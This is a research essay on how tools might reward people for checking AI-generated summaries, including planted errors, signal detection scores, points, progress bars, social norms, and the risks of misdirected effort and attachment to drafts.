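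The usual remedy is to plant known errors. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

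Planting targets can help people find real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, much as the analyst might miss a rare error. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, only a tenth of which contained one. When the researchers added 50 screens with a planted T and told the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the real Ts, with no increase in false alarms.

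The improvement seems to have come mainly from making targets look more common, since planting them without any feedback also worked. In the inequality, this raises the person's estimate of p, the chance of an error, and doesn't change w, so the improvement should fade once the planting stops. But Becker and colleagues also cite research in which baggage screeners said that threat image projection made their work more engaging. This is one of the few signs that people might enjoy a dull checking job more when it contains something to find, though the evidence is screeners' own reports, not a controlled comparison of enjoyment.

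The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When the students looked for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. So planting wrong debt figures would probably do little to help the analyst notice that a summary had left out a lawsuit.

A score must count false alarms too, since someone who rejected every summary would catch every planted error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends an index from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise:

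sensitivity = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of clean cases wrongly flagged)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. Someone who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean summaries scores 1.645. Someone who catches 95% of the errors but flags half of the clean summaries gets the same score, because they are more suspicious but no better at telling good summaries from bad ones.

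Estimating the index takes a lot of data. With 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases, the first person's score would have a standard error of about 0.25, so the true value could easily be 1.2 or 2.1. If one summary in ten contained a planted error, the analyst would have to read 1,000 summaries to see 100 errors, which would take ten weeks at twenty per workday. A score every ten weeks might suit a performance review, but it would come far too late to link a reward to the effort of a particular check.

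The tool could avoid the delay by asking for something that only a check produces, such as the page and line of the notes where the debt figure appears. The analyst can supply that evidence whether the summary was right or wrong, so the tool could reward it immediately and use planted errors only as an occasional audit. This suggestion is untested, and one weakness is that the analyst could ask another AI to find the line. The check might then be just as good and much quicker, but there would be little effort left to reward.

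### What planted errors cost

Planting errors in AI output would require a company to make its product worse on purpose, even though it wants users to trust that product. Airport X-ray machines aren't meant to be trusted in the same way.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a classroom tool in which students set up their own chatbots. When a second AI model rated a student's setup as unclear, too vague or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's answers to be fluent but false. The researchers wanted students to see mistakes and learn about them. But students could not turn this feature off, nothing on the screen told them it was on, and they had no way to tell a planted falsehood from one the chatbot had produced by itself.

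Planting errors could do real damage at work. If an analyst missed a planted figure, it could end up in a memo, so the tool would have to reveal every planted error before anyone used the output. Planting errors also makes a model look less reliable than it is, which could lead people to reject good answers. Announcing the rate ("we alter one summary in ten and always tell you afterwards") would reduce both problems without revealing which summaries were altered.

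People may also learn to recognise the fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. A screener can score well by looking for bad image editing, and an analyst might similarly learn to spot the style of planted mistakes.

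### Money and points

Money is the easiest reward to understand. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the model, when an employer reimburses a fifth of the cost of checking, more workers check and fewer let the quality of their work fall. The effect depends on workers' skill at the task and at checking. But the model assumes that the employer can observe how much someone has checked, which is the hard part of paying for checking.

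Paying people can also make them lose interest in an activity once the pay stops, though this is less of a worry for work they find dull. Holstein and colleagues' targeted bonus seemed to help most on images where people usually beat the AI. People got 57% of those images right with the bonus and 50% without it. To copy that, a tool would need a way to predict when the AI was likely to be wrong.

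Points are cheaper to give than money, but users may value them less. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 British adults practised fractions, most with an AI assistant that gave the answer only if they asked for it. In some groups, a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had solved the problem alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole answer. The points did not significantly reduce requests for answers (odds ratio 0.66, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.40), and people offered points did no better on a later test without the assistant.

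The points were not worth any money, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from a better reward. People did respond to the points, but by asking for help of any kind on fewer problems. This suggests that the points put them off the assistant in general instead of encouraging them to use it well. A points scheme for checking could similarly lead people to avoid the AI on tasks where it would have been useful.

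Another group in the same experiment received information instead of points, and did better than the people who received points. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for next time. These people asked for the answer less often (odds ratio 0.47) and did better on the test (1.51). The evidence is not strong, because the researchers used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would have put both p-values just above 0.05. Still, it fits research showing that praise does the least harm when it gives people information about their work. A checking tool could show the analyst a message such as "You traced the debt figure but not the interest rate it depends on."

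### Showing progress

Any software can reward people by showing their progress. *Making Progress on the Effort Paradox* (Devine and Otto, 2021) added progress information to the card-deck experiment of Kool and colleagues. Of 386 online workers, some saw a bar fill up as they worked and a star after each block, while others saw neither. Workers without progress information avoided the harder task, while those who had it chose the two tasks about equally often. The odds of choosing the harder task were 1.25 times as high with progress information as without it (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.54). Each person made only four choices.

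In a second experiment, 67 people each chose 60 times between decks that varied in difficulty and in whether they had a progress bar. The table shows approximately how a typical person's choices were split when one deck was harder than the other, calculated from the published odds.

| Which deck showed progress | Chose the harder deck |
|---|---|
| Neither | 44% |
| Both | 36% |
| Only the easier one | 30% |
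| Only the harder one | 54% |

People accepted harder work in exchange for seeing their progress. Devine and Otto (2021) reached the same conclusion from four experiments in *Information about task progress modulates cognitive demand avoidance*. But the second row conflicts with the idea that progress makes effort itself more valuable. If it did, people should have avoided the hard deck less when both decks had a bar, and they avoided it more. In the first experiment, where both options also had a bar, they avoided the harder one less. The safest reading is that people like seeing progress and will work somewhat harder to get it, as they would for any other small reward.

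A tool could reward progress on a check even when the analyst finds no error. A progress bar could show that the analyst has traced four of the seven figures in a summary to their source. Devine et al. (2025) describe research in which people work harder as they get closer to a goal, so the bar might help the analyst finish a check they had started. But if the bar advances with every click, the analyst could learn to click without checking.

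### Telling people what others do

An AI tool could use social norms at almost no cost and without scoring users. *Effort Norms Encourage More Exertion but Not Less* (Zohar and Inzlicht, 2026) reports 12 studies in which 1,957 people chose repeatedly between a hard task and an easy one. People who learned that earlier participants consistently chose the hard task put in more effort than people who learned nothing about others. People who learned that earlier participants usually chose the easy task also put in more effort, and this held when the researchers tried to make low effort seem more acceptable.

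It is unclear why both messages raised effort. If people had been copying others or trying to please the experimenter, the second message should have lowered it. Comparing themselves with others may make people try harder, whatever the comparison shows. The result suggests a company might be able to publish an honest, disappointing figure for how many staff check AI output without making matters worse. However, the people in these studies had to do one task or the other, while the analyst can do nothing and save fifteen minutes.

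Zohar and Inzlicht also found that people's choices did not change when they heard about others' effort on an unrelated task, so telling users that their colleagues work hard would probably not help. The message would have to be that colleagues check AI summaries, and it would have to be true. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many said that they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. The survey would support telling users that many people say they check, but not that many people do, since people tend to overstate good habits.

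These studies measured what people chose, so they show that norms affect how much people want to work, but not whether norms affect how much they like it. Another 2026 study, by Yazdanpanah and colleagues, which Lewis (2026) summarises in *Inside the Mind*, comes closer to measuring liking. Before each mental-rotation problem, people saw how unpleasant ten others had supposedly found it. The ratings were random, but people found the problems more unpleasant after seeing high ones. They also learned more from experiences that matched the ratings than from those that contradicted them, so the false impression persisted. A tool that introduces checking as a tedious duty could therefore make it feel more tedious. Showing users genuine reports from people who found checking bearable might make it feel less so.

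### Making the habit outlast the reward

Eisenberger's experiments suggest three ways to make a taste for effort carry over to new situations: vary the tasks, reward effort less often over time, and give the effort a general label. A tool using these methods might ask the analyst to check a debt figure, a quotation and a date on different days, in documents from more than one AI system. It would reward every sound check at first, then an unpredictable and shrinking share of them. It would describe all these checks as one habit, such as checking what one relies on.

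Unpredictable rewards fit the research on persistence, and they resemble the surprise rewards that did not undermine people's interest. Under the invented learning rule, though, rewarding fewer checks would fail. If half of the checks were rewarded, w would settle around 0.5, and the analyst would stop checking summaries with a 5% chance of error. The rule omits the persistence effect. The plan depends on that effect being strong enough in adults doing dull work, which nobody has measured.

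The evidence on labels comes mostly from children. Wang, Radovanovic and colleagues (2024), in *Practice what you preach*, told 80 children aged four and five that trying your best is the most important thing. The children then searched pictures for hidden objects. Half of them earned stickers for how long they tried, and the other half for how many objects they found. Afterwards, all the children got a puzzle box that they didn't know was impossible to open, and they were offered no stickers. The children who had been rewarded for trying kept at it longer (p = 0.01), although both groups had found about the same number of objects and earned similar numbers of stickers.

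This study is one of the cleaner comparisons of rewarding effort with rewarding performance, and it supports rewarding sound checks over caught errors. But the children rewarded for trying already searched for longer on the first picture, before they had earned any stickers, and the gap didn't grow after that. They may have worked out what the experimenter wanted instead of learning to value effort. An adult could likewise check carefully because an employer wanted it, and stop when the employer lost interest.

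### Is it manipulative?

A tool that gives unpredictable rewards to make people like checking sounds like a slot machine, and some users would resent it. A critic could object that conditioning changes what people want without giving them a reason to want it. The analyst already has a reason to check, which is that the figure might be wrong. If that reason is too weak to justify fifteen minutes of checking, the critic could argue, the company should reduce the errors or make them easier to find instead of strengthening the urge to check by other means.

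Companies that sell AI tools also have little to gain from such a design, because people choose these tools to save effort. In the ExtendAI study, more participants said they would use the easier assistant again. Some vendors do offer learning modes that require more effort from users, such as ChatGPT Study Mode, Gemini Guided Learning and Claude Learning Mode. But students can leave these modes whenever they want a direct answer, and withholding answers can discourage weaker students. A vendor might also use the same methods to keep people on its product longer and describe the extra time as diligence.

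The tool can answer part of the objection by telling users what it rewards, why, and how often it plants errors. There is no strong reason to think that disclosing this would spoil the effect. Wang's children knew what earned a sticker, baggage screeners know about the projected threats, and learned industriousness does not depend on people being unaware of the training. Someone who knows all this and keeps using the tool is closer to a runner who uses an app to build a habit than to a gambler.

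Letting people opt in goes further, since they can then decide what they would like to enjoy. But the people most attracted to a checking mode may be those who need it least. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people higher in need for cognition asked the AI for answers less often. Still, people do sometimes sign up in advance for things they know they will avoid on the day, as some do when they join a gym.

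An employer or a school could make the choice instead. An employer has a better motive than a vendor, because it is harmed more when a wrong figure gets through. But it also has more power over users, and an analyst's consent means little if keeping the job depends on using the tool. The airports show how easily a training aid becomes a test that people can fail. Holstein and colleagues argue that workers should know when bonuses are available and how the company sets them, and should help decide how to trade accuracy against mental strain and pay. By the same principle, workers and employers would agree before any errors are planted whether a manager can see an individual's score. Schoolchildren have less say than employees, so a school would need to tell them that some of the answers are false on purpose, which the classroom chatbot did not do.

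## Could a taste for effort make people worse at checking?

Even if a tool led an analyst to enjoy opening the notes to a company report, more wrong figures could end up in memos. The analyst might check summaries that didn't need it, mistake a tiring check for a good one, or become too attached to a draft to see its faults. Researchers have studied the psychology behind each of these risks, but nobody appears to have tested them on people who had learned to enjoy checking AI output, so applying that research to checking is conjecture.

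### Checking the wrong things

Someone whose enjoyment of checking outweighs the effort it takes (w above c in the inequality) checks whether or not an error is likely. This can be a problem when time is limited. Suppose the analyst gets 20 summaries a day and has an hour, which is enough to check four. Four of the summaries concern companies with messy accounts, and each of these has a 15% chance of an error. The other 16 each have a 2.5% chance, so the average is 5%. If a check finds 60% of errors, checking the four risky summaries catches 0.36 errors a day on average. Checking four at random catches 0.12, so it would take three hours of random checking to catch as many.

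People already choose, at least roughly, what to check. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, people often verified outputs that mattered to them professionally or personally and usually accepted answers to everyday questions. The 12 people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described doing the same. A tool that made every check equally attractive could weaken this useful habit.

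*Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task* (Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that people can learn to work hard when the effort isn't useful. Its 30 participants saw the names of colours printed in other colours. Each time, they could name the colour of the letters or read the word, which was easier. Only one of these earned points, and participants had to learn from experience which colours and words signalled that it was naming the colour.

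After 320 trials, the researchers combined a colour and a word that had each signalled that naming the colour would earn points, but now only reading the word did. People often kept naming the colour, more often than on comparison trials where reading also earned points but the colour and word had signalled nothing consistent. Some groups also saw many more stimuli in which a single signal still meant that naming would earn points. The more of these a group saw, the more often its members named the colour when reading would have earned points, and the more slowly they earned points overall. They did this even on stimuli that shared no colour or word with the ones that rewarded naming. They seem to have learned a general tendency to choose the harder task, although each task earned points on half of the trials.

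The study was small, with ten people in each group, and did not measure enjoyment. The participants may have chosen the harder task because they misjudged which one paid, not because they liked it. They improved with practice but were still making these mistakes after 40 trials with immediate feedback. The analyst gets no such feedback on a needless check, because a clean result looks the same whether or not the check was a sensible use of time.

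In the inequality, however, enjoying a check has the same effect as finding it easier. With the invented values used earlier, an analyst with w at 0.8 checks when the chance of error is above 3.3%. An analyst who doesn't enjoy checking but whose c has fallen from 1 to 0.2 does the same, so both skip the safest summaries. None of the experiments on rewarded effort shows adults reaching the point where w exceeds c.

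Even a milder taste for checking could misdirect attention if people enjoy some checks more than others. An analyst who likes tracing figures might trace ten of them and never check whether the summary left out a lawsuit. Rewarding effort could make this worse, because Eisenberger's theory predicts that it weakens people's preference for the easier of two equally useful checks.

### Would it be better to make checks cheaper?

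Making checks easier saves time, which enjoyment doesn't. If links to the sources cut a check from fifteen minutes to three, the analyst could check all 20 summaries in the same hour and catch 0.6 errors a day, more than the selective analyst catches with slow checks. The effort of checking also can't fall below zero, so someone who finds it easy but doesn't enjoy it has no reason to check something that can't be wrong. For most uses of AI, making checks easier is therefore probably a better aim than teaching people to enjoy them.

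This argument is weaker when errors are rare. At a 1% chance of error, a check is worth only 0.06 to an analyst who doesn't enjoy it, so the cost would have to fall to 0.06 for the check to be worthwhile. If cost is proportional to time, the check would have to take less than a minute. A link could make that possible for a debt figure, but there is nothing to link to when a summary leaves something out.

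Some evidence suggests that people check less as they get used to good output. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

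The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because people who had good reason to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it as closely as before. That inference is doubtful, because the inequality implies that people should inspect less when errors are less likely, and better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. The study did not measure code quality, and all four of the main agents received updates during 2025. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation.

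*Looks Fine to Me* provides a more direct test, because the researchers knew which code was defective. After an obvious failure, programmers fixed 12 of 24 defects in the next task. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only one of 11. The samples are small, but the drop suggests that an obvious failure makes people vigilant only briefly. Someone who enjoyed checking would not need a failure to prompt them. One interviewee, who was accepting work without evaluating it, called this "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

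Yet checking less can be the right decision. Even counting the pensioners' whole loss, a check in the earlier example was worth making only when the chance of error was above 1.7%. At 1%, an analyst who kept checking for pleasure would waste the fund's time. If the summary listed a patient's drug doses and an error did ten times as much harm, checks would be worthwhile down to about 0.17%. Enjoyment is therefore most useful where errors are rare and very harmful to someone else, and where it is hard to reduce the effort of finding them.

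### When hard work feels like good work

People sometimes judge the quality of a thing by the effort that went into it, a habit known as the effort heuristic. In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues told people how long poems and paintings had taken to make, then asked them to rate each one. People preferred a painting when they were told it had taken 26 hours rather than four.

The evidence for the heuristic has become less clear since then. FORRT's *The effort heuristic* records a 2023 replication by Ziano and colleagues, which supported the painting experiment but not the poem experiment. A second, revised attempt at the poem experiment had mixed results. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues asked undergraduates to rate the creativity of 20 everyday drawings and reported an "effort-derogation effect", in which effort counted against the work.

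All these experiments concern other people's effort. The analyst would be judging their own, and might reason that a check that took forty minutes and left them with a headache must have been thorough. If so, they would overestimate d, the chance that a check finds an error. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error, and the analyst believes the check finds 90% of errors when it really finds 20%. After finding nothing, they would put the chance of a remaining error at about 0.5%, when it is really 4%.

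Trying harder does not always improve results. Bates (2025) gave 500 adults a paper-folding test with a three-minute limit, then offered half of them £2 if they did better on a second version. The bonus raised the effort people said they would make (p = 0.001), but the estimated effect of the extra effort on scores was almost zero. A repeat with 1,237 people led to the same conclusion, though with less certainty. The estimated effect of effort was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.62, so it could have been zero or fairly large.

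Bates also found a reason to distrust people's reports of their own effort. In another study, 393 people rated their effort before and after a 90-second reasoning test. The earlier ratings were almost unrelated to their scores (a coefficient of 0.03), while the later ones were clearly related (0.24). People who felt they had done well probably concluded they had tried hard. If checkers do the same, their sense of having worked hard may partly reflect a sense of success, so it is poor evidence that they found every error.

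Hard work can even be a sign that a check is going badly. *Anticipating cognitive effort* found that people expected a short task with a high risk of mistakes to take more effort than a longer but easier one. Similarly, the checks that seem hardest to an analyst may be the ones they are most likely to get wrong. If so, an analyst who finds a check exhausting has a reason to look again.

Bates's tests, however, mostly measured ability, and effort can't do much for someone who can't picture how the paper unfolds. Bates accepts that effort matters where persistence counts for more than ability. Tracing a debt figure is one such task, since almost anyone who opens the notes can find it. Noticing a missing lawsuit depends more on knowing what a complete summary would contain, so effort probably helps less. Clay and colleagues, who found no gain in accuracy after rewarding effort, also used short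 tests of mental skill.

Making checking easier can also leave people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a display that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Anyone building such a tool would therefore need to measure how many errors its users catch.

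### Growing attached to a draft

People tend to value things more when they have worked on them, as the IKEA effect shows for furniture. An analyst who has spent two hours correcting and rewording an AI draft may therefore be reluctant to find more errors in it. This would reduce V, the value of fixing an error in the inequality, because each error found would also spoil work the analyst had grown fond of. If V fell from 10 to 6, the analyst would check only when the chance of error exceeded 27.8%, instead of 16.7%.

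This attachment does occur with AI-assisted work. In *The Influence of Effort on the Perceived Value of Generative AI* (Mehler, Ellenrieder and Buxmann, 2024), 174 people in Germany created images with an AI and valued them more when they had put more effort into making them. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people felt more ownership of a story when they had to write longer prompts, and those who felt they had worked harder also reported more ownership. But the benefit levelled off at prompts of about 150 words. Beyond that, ownership no longer rose with effort and averaged about 4.6, compared with 6.2 for people who wrote without AI.

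Other results also suggest that effort alone creates little attachment. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), professionals prepared a case with different kinds of AI support. None of these made the work seem to take less effort, but people felt less ownership with every one of them than when they read the case unaided. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students claimed 44.6% of their code as their own when they used ChatGPT and 80.8% when they did not. Since people generally feel less ownership of work done with AI, attachment to AI drafts may be a smaller problem than attachment to drafts they write themselves.

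Some people, however, become attached after very little work. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people who relied heavily on AI drafts, often making only small edits, still reported ownership and satisfaction. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), when people described a task whose result felt like their own, 42% said they could definitely have done it without AI, compared with 63% for tasks whose result did not. People may therefore feel most attached to the work they are least able to check. The same study found that rejecting bad AI output can strengthen ownership, so repeatedly checking a draft might make the analyst fonder of it.

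None of these studies measured whether ownership made people miss errors, and no published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done so for AI-assisted work. The closest is an experiment in *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested sentences with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half a video that also explained how it worked. The second group left more mistakes in their letters, which Rismani and colleagues suggest may reflect too much trust. But the experiment varied what people knew about the assistant, not how much the letter felt like theirs, and their sense of ownership seemed to depend more on what the assistant let them do than on how well they understood it. The experiment therefore provides little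 evidence about the effect of attachment.

There is also evidence that ownership makes people take better care of their work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which programmers fixed about half of their own defects, mostly, they said, because they felt responsible for their code. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), people felt less ownership of goals that an AI had written for them and were less likely to have acted on them two weeks later. Ownership accounted for about a third of the difference in whether they acted. An analyst who regards the memo as their own may worry more about a wrong figure in it, which would raise V. Pride could make the analyst both look for errors before the memo goes out and defend it afterwards. We can't tell which effect is larger without a study that plants errors in people's own AI-assisted work.

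### What rewarding good judgement could prevent

Misdirected effort is the easiest of these problems to address, because a tool could reward people for judging well when to check. Before deciding, the analyst would state the chance q that a summary contains an error. Once the truth was known, they would earn

1 − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if there was an error and 0 if there was not. On average, people earn most under this rule by stating the chance they really believe, so it rewards them for recognising safe summaries as well as risky ones.

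When errors are rare, however, the rule barely rewards telling risky summaries from safe ones. With the 20 summaries described earlier, an analyst who correctly stated 15% for the risky ones and 2.5% for the others would earn an average of 0.955 per summary, while one who stated 5% for all of them would earn 0.9525. A tool could magnify the difference by paying more per point, but it would also need a record of which summaries contained errors, and planted errors would have to appear more often in risky summaries than in safe ones. Even then, people might adjust slowly. Bustamante and colleagues paid people for judging correctly when effort was worthwhile and told them the result every time, yet they only gradually stopped overworking.

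Rewarding the decision to check would not stop people mistaking effort for quality, since they make that mistake during or after the check. A tool would also have to let analysts rate how sure they are that no error remains, and score the accuracy of that rating. An analyst who was 99% sure after a long check but had missed a planted omission would then learn that a tiring check can still miss errors.

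Attachment is the hardest to prevent. A tool can't easily plant an error in a draft that the analyst has just spent two hours rewriting, because they would probably remember what they wrote and notice the change. Rewards for good judgement on other people's drafts might not carry over to the analyst's own draft if they believe it is better. A colleague who had not worked on the draft could check it without that bias, but would take no pride in it and would find the same fifteen minutes of checking dull.
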